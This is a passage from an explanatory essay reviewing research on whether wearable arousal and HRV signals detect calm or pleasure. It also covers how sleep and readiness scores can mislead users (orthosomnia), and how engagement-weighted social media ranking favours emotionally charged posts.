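In *Feeling good*, Shiota, Neufeld and colleagues (2011) compared several pleasant states in the same people. Participants first looked at an X for 60 seconds and tried to clear their minds. They then watched slides meant to cause one emotion, or slides of household objects such as a vacuum cleaner, and rated their feelings. The table gives approximate averages. The fourth column shows the change in the gap between heartbeats, so a positive number means a slower heart. The last column shows the change in respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the part of HRV that comes from breathing.

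| Slides | Intended feeling | Sweat responses | Heartbeat gap (ms) | Breathing-related HRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects | none | 1.75 | +17 | about 0 |
| Rising sums of money | enthusiasm | 3.75 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Childhood characters such as Big Bird | love for a caregiver | 1.95 | −5 | −0.30 |
| Baby animals | tenderness | 1.45 | −1 | −0.20 |
| Far Side cartoons | amusement | 1.99 | +15 | 0.02 |
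| Panoramic views | awe | 1.25 | +15 | −0.40 |

Panoramas produced the fewest sweat responses, but they averaged only half a response fewer than household objects, a gap that may be due to chance. The heart slowed about as much for awe as for household objects, so heart rate could not distinguish awe from indifference. Heart rate variability fell for awe, tenderness and enthusiasm. Slides of money, which participants could only look forward to, caused about three times as many sweat responses as the panoramas.

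That contrast fits a distinction drawn by the clinical psychologist Paul Gilbert, who proposes that one kind of pleasant feeling drives people to pursue things and another soothes them once they feel safe and have enough. He links the first to dopamine and the sympathetic branch, and the second to the brain's opioids and the parasympathetic branch. The division only roughly resembles the one between wanting and liking, since people also like things while excited. Elation, for example, involves high arousal but not the pursuit of anything. If Gilbert is broadly right, a sweat sensor will mostly detect the driving kind.

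### Could heart-rate variability detect calm?

HRV may fill this gap, because the parasympathetic branch is more active when people are at ease. There is some evidence for this. Garmin's stress score, which relies partly on HRV, fell when students felt calmer. *Associations Between Positive Affect and Heart Rate Variability* (Schneider, Rominger and Schwerdtfeger, 2025) reviewed 36 studies with 5,501 participants. In one of them, which followed 117 adults through daily life, an HRV measure called RMSSD was higher when people felt calm and lower when they felt excited. A study of 161 patients with a heart-rhythm disorder called long QT syndrome found the same pattern using a different measure of HRV.

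However, the pattern was the opposite when the researchers compared the 117 adults with one another. Those who felt excited and energetic more often across the study had higher RMSSD on average. Suppose Ben is often enthusiastic and averages 50 ms, while Clara rarely is and averages 30 ms. Ben's RMSSD drops to 44 in an enthusiastic hour, and Clara's rises to 34 in a calm one. An app that used the same threshold for everyone could judge Ben to be calmer in his enthusiastic hour than Clara in her calm one.

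The app could compare each wearer with her own baseline, as Garmin's algorithm does, but it would have to account for movement and posture. In *Heart Rate Variability's Association with Positive and Negative Affect in Daily Life*, volunteers wore heart monitors for seven days. Physical activity was strongly related to higher heart rate (a slope of 0.56) and to lower RMSSD (−0.29). After the researchers adjusted for body position and type of activity, RMSSD in the five minutes before a survey had no clear link with positive feeling, and heart rate had only a weak one (0.14). None of the HRV measures was related to negative feeling.

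The 36 studies show no consistent pattern, and Schneider and colleagues judged them too different to pool. Twenty-one used the PANAS, so much of this literature concerns energetic feelings and provides little evidence about calm. Results look more promising in studies where researchers asked directly about calm. Among 34 adults who tried an exercise designed to help with depression, those whose soothing feelings grew more also had larger rises in HRV. But in a study of 91 women, HRV was highest at moderate levels of positive feeling, so the same reading could come from a woman who felt very good or from one who felt hardly any pleasure.

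### Cold water, slow breaths and boredom

Many things raise HRV without making anyone content. Cooling the face sets off the diving response, a reflex that slows the heart. *The diving response and cardiac vagal activity* (2022) pooled 17 papers with 311 participants and found a moderate to large rise in RMSSD, a measure of HRV, when people cooled their faces, dived or sat in water.

Heart rate variability (HRV) can also rise during pain. In an experiment that Schneider's team reviewed, 238 adults did a task designed to make them feel calm, excited or neither, and then took a painful cold test. RMSSD, a measure of HRV, rose more steeply from the first stage to the second in both the calm and the excited groups than in the neutral one. The steeper rise therefore did not distinguish calm from excitement.

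According to *Effects of voluntary slow breathing on heart rate and heart rate variability*, people use slow breathing to protect their physical and mental health because it may act on the parasympathetic branch of the nervous system. It may well relax them, but it can also raise RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability (HRV), in someone who feels nothing in particular. Endurance training also tends to raise resting HRV, so a fit but unhappy runner may score higher than a contented neighbour who never exercises.

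In a study of 63 adults, those who felt calmer during the day had higher RMSSD that night. A pleasant day may therefore raise RMSSD only during sleep, when the person no longer feels anything about the day and dinner, alcohol and a late bedtime also affect the reading.

Looking for low arousal instead would not help either. Tiredness involves less arousal than calm, and sadness less than happiness, so even a perfect arousal sensor would rank tiredness above calm and sadness above happiness. Boredom and contentment may also be hard to tell apart. A bored passenger on a long flight and a woman reading happily in her garden both sit still, breathe slowly and have a slow pulse.

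### HRV and a good life

HRV might still indicate how well someone's life is going, even if it cannot show how they feel at a given moment. Schneider and colleagues found the most consistent positive links when HRV was measured at rest and when positive feeling was measured as a lasting trait. People who often feel good may cope better with stress, which would put less strain on the heart. High HRV may also reflect a brain that is better at regulating emotions, which could help people feel good more often.

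The evidence is mixed, though. Twelve of the 36 studies found no relationship, including the largest, of 967 women. Bylsma, DeMarree and colleagues (2024) combined laboratory recordings from 303 adults with surveys in daily life. Their paper, *Resting vagally‐mediated heart rate variability in the laboratory*, found that resting HRV was related to negative feelings and to how people managed their emotions, but had no significant link with positive feeling. That pattern would fit a measure of resilience better than a measure of enjoyment.

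HRV is better supported as a sign of physical health. A meta-analysis by Hillebrand and colleagues found that people without known heart disease were less likely to have a first cardiovascular event if their HRV was higher. A watch company can reasonably tell customers that, but a rise in HRV from one week to the next does not necessarily mean a more enjoyable week.

### Do pleasant feelings speed recovery from stress?

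According to the undoing hypothesis, positive emotions help the body return to normal after stress. If so, a falling pulse could be evidence of pleasure in the right circumstances. In a typical experiment, volunteers learn that they must give a speech, which raises their heart rate and blood pressure. They then watch a pleasant or a neutral film while researchers time their recovery.

*The undoing effect of positive emotions* (Behnke, Pietruch and colleagues, 2023) combined 16 such studies, with 1,220 participants and 72 effect sizes. In most cases, people recovered no faster during positive emotions than in neutral conditions. Recovery was faster when measured with a composite index, which merges several heart and blood vessel measurements into one score.

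Averaging several measures into a composite can reveal an effect that single measures miss, because averaging cancels some of the noise. Suppose a pleasant film speeds recovery by 0.2 standard deviations on each of five measures. If the noise in the five is independent, averaging makes it √5 times smaller, so the effect grows to 0.2 × √5 = 0.45 standard deviations. If the noise in each pair correlates at 0.3, the effect grows to only about 0.30. The undoing effect may therefore be real but small. However, studies that calculated a composite may have differed from the others in other ways, so a large new experiment is needed to check the result.

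Research on HRV adds little support for the idea that positive feelings speed recovery from stress. In a study of 65 adults covered by Schneider's review, people who were generally cheerful recovered more efficiently after stress, but people who felt more positive at the time recovered less efficiently. Four other studies found no link between positive feeling and HRV during recovery. Even if positive feelings do speed recovery, arousal falls when stress ends whether or not anything pleasant follows, so a sensor would have to identify pleasure from a slightly faster fall in one person on one occasion.

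### Which feelings people want

These blind spots matter more because many people value calm. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai developed a questionnaire, the Affect Valuation Index, that asks people which feelings they would like to have, which she calls ideal affect, and which they usually have. Tsai and colleagues found that people in Western samples tend to value excitement and similar states more than people in East Asian samples do, while the East Asian samples tend to place more value on calm.

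Surveys suggest that most Westerners still prefer calm to excitement. Lomas and colleagues reported in 2023 that when the Gallup World Poll asked people whether they would rather have a calm life or an exciting one, a majority chose calm in 96 per cent of the 116 countries surveyed. This is compatible with Westerners valuing excitement more than people in some other cultures do. If 60 per cent of people in one country and 80 per cent in another chose calm, excitement would be more popular in the first country, but most people there would still prefer calm.

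People who prefer a calm life may not enjoy calm moments more. Someone with insecure work or a war nearby, for example, may choose calm because she has had enough upheaval. However, interviews also suggest that people associate happiness with calm. When Delle Fave and colleagues asked people in 12 countries to define happiness, about 30 per cent of the descriptions mentioned qualities such as peace of mind, harmony or contentment, and about 14 per cent mentioned joy, vitality or enthusiasm.

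Age matters as well as culture. Younger children are more likely than older ones to prefer excited states to calm ones. Among adults, many studies have found that older people feel calmer than younger people. A few have found no difference, but a 2024 review found none in which older adults felt less calm. Results for excitement are mixed, though most studies find similar levels at all ages. Poor health may explain some of the declines that other studies report. In data from 39,958 Australians, excitement and other energetic feelings fell with age, but they rose with age once Windsor and colleagues adjusted for difficulties with tasks such as climbing stairs.

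### Whose enjoyment goes missing

An arousal measure could distort these differences. In an invented example, a grandmother spends 30 minutes of a day in excited enjoyment and 240 in contentment, while her grandson spends 120 minutes excited and 60 contented. A sensor that detected every excited minute and no contented ones would record 30 minutes for her and 120 for him. He would appear happier, although she had 270 pleasant minutes and he had 180. The real error could be larger, because Mendes found that older adults sometimes show much smaller sympathetic responses to the same emotion.

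Arousal signals would also underrate the enjoyment of people who like being alone. Studies of daily life consistently find that people feel calmer and less excited when alone. People also feel calmer at home and at leisure, and more excited at work, so an employer who gave staff wristbands might conclude that they enjoyed themselves more at work than at home. Adding sensors for the smiling muscles in the cheeks would not correct this, since experiments have found that these muscles are less active, and skin conductance is lower, in calm pleasant states than in excited ones.

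Liu and colleagues found that people felt both more excited and calmer during satisfying contact with others, but only the calm was still higher two hours later. A device that recorded only the excitement of a dinner with friends would miss the calm that lasted until bedtime. Mindfulness practice tends to increase calm without increasing excitement, and early studies that measured only energetic feelings often found no link between mindfulness and feeling good. A company that judged its meditation course by participants' pulse could make the same mistake and cancel a course that people enjoyed.

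## Sleep and readiness scores: people who optimise their own numbers

A company that judges a meditation course by pulse readings makes decisions for other people, but someone who wears a watch or ring to bed can make similar decisions for herself. The device gives her a score every morning, and she can try to raise it the next night.

In 2017 the psychologist Kelly Glazer Baron and her colleagues described three patients who pursued perfect sleep data. They coined the word "orthosomnia" for this pursuit, by analogy with orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with healthy eating. Rush University's *Sleep Trackers Can Prompt Sleep Problems* summarises the cases.

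Mr R, aged 39, got a tracker from his girlfriend. He concluded from its data that he was tired, irritable and absent-minded only after nights of less than eight hours, so he went to bed each night feeling pressure for the tracker to show eight hours in the morning.

In *Why your sleep tracker could sabotage your shut-eye*, Mosley describes Ms B, a 27-year-old who complained of waking unrefreshed. A night in a sleep laboratory showed plenty of deep sleep, but she trusted her tracker more and asked, "Then why does my Fitbit say I am sleeping poorly?" Her doctors offered therapy for insomnia, but she could not afford it and did not come back.

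Mr B, aged 69, benefited from his tracker. He showed the data to his doctor, who ordered a sleep study. The study found sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during the night, and he later came off his sleep medication.

Trackers can mislead people in three ways. The figure may be wrong, as Ms B's seems to have been. It may be right but measure something other than what the wearer wants. Checking it may also change how the wearer sleeps and feels, as it seems to have done for Mr R.

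### Longer in bed, but little more sleep

All three patients spent more and more time in bed to raise their figures. Sleep therapists judge a night partly by its sleep efficiency:

sleep efficiency = 100 × time asleep ÷ time in bed

Suppose a man sleeps for 6.5 of the 7.5 hours he spends in bed, a sleep efficiency of 87 per cent. He starts going to bed two hours earlier and now sleeps for 6.75 of 9.5 hours, or 71 per cent. He sleeps 15 minutes longer but lies awake for an extra hour and three-quarters. If his tracker counts one of those waking hours as sleep because he is lying still, it will show 7.75 hours, and he will think the plan is working.

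Therapists who treat insomnia often limit a patient's time in bed so that she sleeps through most of it. Lying awake leaves time for worry. Dawson and colleagues (2023) describe people who watch the clock at night and calculate how much sleep they can still get, which keeps them awake. The editorial *Orthosomnia* similarly explains that the problem persists because falling asleep is largely automatic and requires a person to be less alert, so attention and effort get in the way.

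Some people also try to influence the sensor directly. A woman named Indi told Refinery29 that she kept waking up and was careful not to move too much in bed because she wanted her watch to show good results. Within about three weeks, she noticed that her sleep was getting worse. This is only one person's account, but it shows how a wearer can game a movement sensor without meaning to deceive anyone.

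### When the number is wrong

A sleep score typically combines time asleep, awakenings and estimated sleep stages into a single number, often from 0 to 100. Recovery and readiness scores, such as those from WHOOP and Oura, add resting heart rate and HRV. Some also include breathing rate, skin temperature or the previous day's activity.

Researchers check sleep trackers against polysomnography, a laboratory recording of brain waves, heartbeat and other signals. The table summarises how well the parts of a sleep score match these recordings.

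| Part of the score | How the device estimates it | Comparison with the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Time asleep | lack of movement, often with pulse | fairly close in healthy sleepers, too high in people who lie awake without moving |
| REM (dreaming) sleep | movement and pulse | improving, but still less accurate than a full sleep study |
| Deep and light sleep | movement and pulse | unreliable in the devices of 2017 |
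| Overall score | the company's own formula | laboratories have no equivalent score |

The evidence on healthy sleepers comes from *Actigraphy in studies on insomnia* (Rösler, van der Lande and colleagues, 2022), which also states that movement recordings have so far been of little help in diagnosing or treating insomnia. Baron told The Hospitalist in 2022 that wrist devices had become better at recognising REM sleep since they began to record heart rate.

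The overall score is the hardest part to check. A company could test whether its score predicts how alert people are the next day, but that is a different test from comparing the device with brain recordings. In 2022, Robson, Ellis and Elder noted that most of the measures behind sleep feedback had not passed a check against accurate recordings.

When a tracker and its wearer disagree, either may be wrong. *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables* reports that such disagreements occur in 9 to 50 per cent of people with insomnia, who usually report less sleep than the sensors record. Some of them underestimate their sleep, but *Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia decreases the discrepancy between objective and subjective measures of sleep* points out that others may be right, because movement sensors can count lying still as sleep. A tracker could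 therefore wrongly reassure a woman who lay awake for two hours.

### When the number is right but beside the point

Baron says patients tell her they are not getting enough REM sleep. Even if their trackers are correct, low REM is not a sleep disorder in itself, and doctors have no treatment for it. It may be normal for that person or a side effect of a medicine such as an antidepressant.

Recorded hours of sleep are more useful, but they don't reliably show whether someone slept well. Among the Dutch students who wore Garmin watches, recorded hours were only loosely linked to how well the students said they had slept.

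Readiness scores are a worse guide to enjoyment than sleep scores because they depend on heart rate and HRV, which follow strain on the body. Suppose a woman dances at her sister's wedding until one in the morning, drinks three glasses of wine and sleeps for five and a half hours. Overnight, her heart rate is higher and her HRV lower than usual, and her readiness score falls from 84 to 49. Every measurement may be accurate, and the score may be a good reason to postpone a hard run. But it doesn't measure how much she enjoyed the wedding, and if she used it to choose her evenings, she would skip the next one.

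Some people do give up evenings like this for their sleep. Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia*, asked people in the United Kingdom to rate six statements about sleep interfering with life, such as "My healthy sleeping habits are restricting my life", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Among 473 people, the average total was 12.5, or about 2 per statement, so people generally disagreed.

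The same survey included six statements about following strict sleep rules, such as "I feel at peace with myself when I follow a strict sleep routine". These drew more agreement, about 3.3 per statement. People with strict rules tended to be conscientious and had no more insomnia than others, so a strict routine may suit some of them.

### When a false score changes how people feel

Researchers give volunteers made-up feedback to separate the effect of a score from the effect of sleep. In *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*, Semler and Harvey (2005) told 22 people with insomnia, on three mornings, that they had slept well or badly. Movement recordings showed no difference in sleep between nights described as good and nights described as bad, but people had more negative thoughts on days when they were told they had slept badly.

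Gavriloff and colleagues imitated a wearable more closely in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018). They gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that displayed invented feedback when they got up, showing poor sleep efficiency to 32 of them and good sleep efficiency to the other 31. The participants rated their symptoms before seeing the feedback and again at noon and three o'clock, then took computer tests in a laboratory that evening.

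The table gives the evening differences in standard deviations. The last column converts each difference, as for drug cues, into the chance that a random person from the bad-news group did worse than a random person from the good-news group.

| Evening measure | Difference | Chance of doing worse after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling alert | 0.79 | 71% |
| Sleepiness and fatigue | 0.55 | 65% |
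| Attention drawn to sleep-related material | 0.20 (not significant) | 56% |
| Vigilance test | 0.12 (not significant) | 53% |

The false score changed how alert people said they felt but had no clear effect on how quickly and steadily they responded in the vigilance test. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on performance. It also compared good news only with bad news, so it cannot show whether good news made people feel better or bad news made them feel worse.

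Draganich and Erdal's *Placebo sleep affects cognitive functioning* (2014) did find an effect on performance, in two studies with 164 participants in total. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *You Can Get Placebo Sleep*, the researchers told some participants that they had spent 16.2 per cent of the night in REM sleep and others that they had spent 28.7 per cent. Both figures were invented. The participants then took a test in which they listened to a series of numbers and kept adding them.

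Scientific American's *An Unusual Cure for Not Enough Sleep* reports that people who believed they had slept badly got 44 per cent of the answers right, compared with 70 per cent for those who believed they had slept well. In a follow-up study, the scores were 52 and 64 per cent. How well people said they had slept made no difference to their results.

The effect shrank from 26 points to 12 when the researchers repeated the experiment. Someone who has just heard that she slept badly may try less hard, or guess what the researchers expect. The result would then be a finding about motivation. This may also explain why Gavriloff's team, who gave the feedback in the morning and the test in the evening, found so little. The Conversation's *Think positively about sleep by all means* also criticises the study's reasoning and stresses that real sleep loss affects hormones and immunity as well as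 concentration.

*Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* describes an experiment that varied both how long people slept and how long they thought they had slept. After five hours in bed, people had more slow brain waves during the day, a sign of sleepiness, but the increase was smaller when they believed they had slept for eight hours. People who had eight hours in bed but believed they had slept for only five showed no increase. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers call for new studies with outcomes chosen in advance.

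The closest thing to a failed replication is a test of healthy sleepers, *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022). The researchers had 54 people keep sleep diaries and told them an algorithm would calculate a personal score. After a week, they emailed each person a false score of either 92 out of 100, with a smiling face, or 22 out of 100, with an unhappy one. Among the 46 people with complete data, the groups did not differ significantly in racing thoughts at bedtime, anxiety or reported sleep over the following week.

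A single email differs from a score that appears every morning, and a good sleeper may not have believed a score of 22. Unlike Mr R, the volunteers were also not trying to improve their sleep. The idea that bad scores gradually ruin people's sleep rests mainly on case reports. The experiments support the smaller claim that a bad score can make people with insomnia feel worse that day.

This also tempts companies to inflate their scores. If a company judged its tracker by how rested customers said they felt, it could add ten points to every score, and customers might well feel more rested without sleeping any longer.

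### How common is orthosomnia?

Estimates of how common orthosomnia is depend heavily on the definition. Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, surveyed 523 adults and counted those who met four conditions. The last was based on a questionnaire about worry over sleep, scored from 10 to 50. The table shows how many people remained at each step.

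| Condition | People remaining | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| No severe general anxiety | 417 | 79.7% |
| Regular use of a sleep tracker | 137 | 26.2% |
| Symptoms of insomnia | 83 | 15.9% |
| Sleep worry of 30 or more | 73 | 14.0% |
| Sleep worry of 35 or more | 45 | 8.6% |
| Sleep worry of 40 or more | 16 | 3.0% |

The 14 per cent estimate is too high. People who did not use a tracker had a median worry score of 30, so about half would have met the estimate's worry threshold too. The threshold excluded only 10 of the 83 tracker users with insomnia, so the estimate is little more than a count of people who have both a tracker and trouble sleeping. We cannot tell even from the 3 per cent figure whether the tracker caused the worry, since people may buy a tracker because they sleep badly. The participants had a median age of 21 and 81 per cent were women, so none of these figures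 applies to adults in general.

Guldbrandsen's team defined orthosomnia without reference to trackers. They wrote new statements for their scale and kept those that formed two clear groups, about interference with life and about rigid habits. They dropped a third group, about tracking, because it had only two statements. On this scale, a person who has never owned a watch can have severe orthosomnia, and someone who checks one every hour may have none. The scale has no cutoff yet, so it cannot be used to estimate what percentage of people have orthosomnia. According to the editorial on orthosomnia, it is not yet an established disorder.

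### Users who benefit, and those who notice nothing

In *Sleep in the age of technology*, Berge, Lundekvam and colleagues (2026) asked 1,002 Norwegian adults about sleep apps, and 461 had used one. Most of the apps ran on smartwatches. The paper's percentages for all users, such as 15.4 per cent for better sleep, match the men's answers alone, so the figures below combine the men's and women's answers.

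| Statement | Share of users who agreed |
|---|---|
| I learned a lot about my own sleep | 48% |
| The app was very useful | 41% |
| The app helped to improve my sleep | 13% |
| The app made me more worried about my sleep | 16% |
| The app made me stressed about my sleep | 13% |
| The app led to worse sleep | 3% |

Many more users said the app was informative than said it changed their sleep. About five times as many reported better sleep as reported worse sleep, but slightly more said they had become worried than said they slept better. Users under 36 reported more benefits and more harm than older users, and 23.5 per cent of them had become more worried. People with insomnia reported modestly more harm than people without it (11.6 against 10.2 on a scale from 5 to 25).

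These answers are users' own judgements of cause and effect, and only a fifth of the people invited took part. Still, 38 per cent of app users had insomnia, compared with 34 per cent of people who had never used an app, a difference that could be due to chance. If trackers often caused insomnia, the gap would probably be larger.

Other surveys give mixed results. *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, a Canadian study from 2025, cites research that links wearables with longer and better sleep. *Sleep Health, Individual Characteristics, Lifestyle Factors, and Marathon Completion Time* found that marathon runners who used trackers in 2016 were less satisfied with their sleep, and suggests that they were trying too hard or getting inaccurate data. The runners may also have bought trackers because they were already dissatisfied.

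Accurate feedback can help some anxious sleepers. The Psychologist describes an earlier study in which people with insomnia worried less about sleep after a movement recording showed them that they were overestimating how long they took to fall asleep. Baron does not oppose trackers. She looks briefly at her patients' data for how long and how regularly they sleep, and ignores the sleep stages. Mr B used to say that his device had diagnosed his apnoea. It could not have done that, but without its data his doctor might not have ordered the sleep study.

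## Social feeds and viral news: engagement as a stand-in for arousal

A social media company records what its users do, such as clicking, replying, sharing or lingering on a post, rather than taking readings from their bodies. These actions take some energy, and people who are angry or amused may be readier to act than people who are sad or content. If so, a company that ranks posts by the reactions they attract is partly selecting for arousal.

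### How a feed ranks posts

About 42 million people a day use X, formerly Twitter, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. They write some 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each. Software removes illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user and puts them in order. The company earns money from advertising, so it wants users to stay, but "keep her entertained" is too vague a goal for scoring a single post. The software predicts particular actions instead. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, explain. In simplified form, the score of a post for one user is:

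score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Each P is the predicted chance that the user will take that action, and each w is a weight the company chooses. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a predicted reply could weigh up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, citing code that Twitter published in 2023.

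Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's garden photograph and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. At the highest reply weight, the photograph scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235. She has a 2 per cent chance of liking a post that insults her political party and a 2 per cent chance of replying to it furiously, so that post scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.56 and ranks above the photograph.

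### Which articles readers e-mailed

The best-known evidence that arousal helps content spread comes from *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011), a study of the 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008. One in five made the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Raters scored a random 2,566 of all the articles from 1 to 5 on how much awe, anger, anxiety and sadness each evoked.

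The table shows how an article's chance of making the list changed when it evoked one standard deviation more of an emotion. The last column applies the change to an article that started with a 20 per cent chance.

| Emotion | Headline that scored high | One standard deviation | Change in chance | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awe | "Rare Treatment Is Reported to Cure AIDS Patient" | 0.71 points | +30% | 26% |
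| Anger | "What Red Ink? Wall Street Paid Hefty Bonuses" | 0.51 points | +34% | 27% |
| Anxiety | "For Stocks, Worst Single-Day Drop in Two Decades" | 0.64 points | +21% | 24% |
| Sadness | "Maimed on 9/11, Trying to Be Whole Again" | 0.41 points | −16% | 17% |

These figures control for an article's length, its author's fame, its position on the home page and how useful, interesting and surprising it was. Half a point more anger raised an article's chance of making the list about as much as an extra 2.9 hours as the lead story. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant but had opposite effects, so pleasantness alone cannot explain what readers shared. Pleasantness still mattered, since positive articles were more likely to make the list than negative ones.

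Berger and Milkman argue that awe, anger and anxiety increase sharing because they arouse people to act, and that sadness reduces it because it lowers arousal. But they took each emotion's arousal level from psychological theory and did not measure readers' physical responses. Awe fits the theory less well than the others, since awe-inspiring views produced few sweat responses in the slide experiment by Shiota and colleagues. Readers may send awe-inspiring articles for another reason, such as to make a good impression. Practical usefulness also raised by 30 per cent an article's chance of being widely shared, as much as awe did, and a useful article need not excite anyone. The result for sadness is the weakest, and was significant only at the 10 per cent level when the researchers compared articles within the same section of the newspaper.

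Two small experiments tested the explanation more directly. In one, 49 people read about a sausage company that had hired a new spokesman, either a farmer or, in the funnier version, a rabbi. Their average willingness to share the story (on a scale from 1 to 7) was 2.92 for the farmer and 3.97 for the rabbi. In the other, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. Average willingness to share was 3.37 when the airline offered to help pay and 5.71 when it refused. People who read the funnier or more infuriating version also rated themselves as more active and "fired up", and those ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in sharing. Both arousal and sharing were self-reported, however, and the airline's refusal to pay may also have made people more willing to share the story because it was a more useful warning to friends.

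### Jogging on the spot

If arousal itself causes sharing, its source should not matter. Berger (2011), in *Arousal increases social transmission of information*, tested this with emotional videos and exercise. Students who had jogged on the spot were more likely than those who had not to e-mail a news article to others, although the exercise had nothing to do with the article. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do We Share Stories, News, and Information With Others?* presents the result as evidence that arousal boosts sharing "whether due to emotional stimuli or otherwise".

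The exercise result came from 40 students and has not been replicated. *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?* reports two repetitions, with 111 and 160 students, that raised arousal in the same way and found no effect on willingness to share articles. The new studies asked about sharing on social media instead of by e-mail, but a general effect of arousal should have appeared in both cases.

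This failure undermines the idea that a racing heart makes people share whatever they are reading. People may still share a story because the story itself arouses them, but the evidence for this is also mixed. In *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content*, Americans in online experiments more often chose to pass on positive, low-arousal stories. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, people retold stories along a chain, and negative and threatening details survived better than neutral ones, but disgusting details did not. Remembering a detail is a different task from choosing a story to pass on, which may explain part of the disagreement.

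### Negative words in headlines

Clicking on a headline is more private than sharing an article, and different emotions seem to drive it. Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy tested its headlines by randomly showing visitors different versions for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. Because the story stayed the same within each test, a difference in clicks must have come from the presentation.

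On average, 1.39 per cent of Upworthy headline views led to a click. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised that rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. For a headline shown 100,000 times, one more negative word would mean about 1,422 clicks instead of 1,390. Gains this small can add up for a website that tests every headline. Upworthy's audience clicked more on negative wording even though the site described itself as a positive news outlet.

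The results for particular emotions do not fit the arousal explanation. The table compares them with the *New York Times* results. Both columns show the change for a one-standard-deviation increase in the emotion, but raters judged the emotion in the newspaper articles, while Robertson's team counted words from an emotion dictionary.

| Emotion | Usual arousal | Being e-mailed | Being clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
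| Anger | high | +34% | no clear effect |
| Anxiety or fear | high | +21% | −0.7% |
| Sadness | low | −16% | +0.7% |

Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words expressing anger and fear would increase clicks. They suggest that people share in public with their reputation and group loyalty in mind, but click to satisfy their own interest. If so, a feed ranked by shares would favour different emotions from one ranked by clicks, and only the feed ranked by shares would in effect select for arousal.

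Word counts are also a crude guide to what a reader feels. In one test, the most successful headline was a cheerful hint about cannabis that counted as negative because it contained a swear word. Robertson and colleagues stress that their results measure clicks and do not show that readers felt worse.

### What Twitter users felt and what they wanted

Milli's team did ask readers how they felt. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. They judged what emotions the tweet's author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

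The table shows how much higher the algorithm's tweets scored than the latest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Emotion | Expressed by the author | Felt by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Anxiety | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Sadness | +0.22 | +0.09 |
| Happiness | – | +0.12 |
| Anger, political tweets only | +0.75 | +0.37 |

Readers felt more of all four emotions, and happiness rose as much as anxiety did. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, because they assumed companies keep the version of a feed that brings users back. The results look more like selection for strong feeling of any kind, with anger rising much more than the other emotions. They don't cleanly fit selection for arousal, because sadness, usually a low-arousal emotion, rose as well.

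When asked what they wanted, people rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets overall, a very small advantage, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the same algorithm that increased time spent also chose political tweets that people said they wanted less. Those political tweets also made readers feel worse about the opposing side (−0.17).

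The users were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and each gave only a snapshot. Epstein's team later found a related gap on the same platform, between users' values and those expressed in their feeds. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 Americans how important they considered 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security, and used software to label the values expressed by posts in their feeds. They compared the two sets of values with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other.

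Posts from accounts that people followed matched their own values fairly well (0.30). The algorithm promoted values slightly opposed to theirs (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A repeat study again found a negative match for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not, perhaps because they were arguing. Only 6.8 per cent of engagements were replies, but if each reply counted as much as 27 likes and every other action counted as one like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total weight. An angry reply would then bring the user more posts to reply to angrily. The team has not tested this feedback loop experimentally, and its data on users' own engagement cover only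 961 actions by 149 people, of which about 65 would be replies.

### Facebook's five points for a reaction

Facebook made a similar choice of weights, which its staff discussed in internal documents. Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave the documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the *Washington Post* reported on them in October 2021. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook had introduced emoji reactions such as "love", "wow", "sad" and "angry" because people were talking to each other less on the site. Its ranking algorithm counted each reaction as five likes because Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort and so signalled a stronger emotional impression.

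In a simplified version of the formula, a post with 100 likes and 60 "love" reactions scores 100 + 5 × 60 = 400, and so does a post with 100 likes and 60 "angry" reactions. The formula gave extra weight to strong feelings, whether positive or negative, just as skin conductance rises with both.

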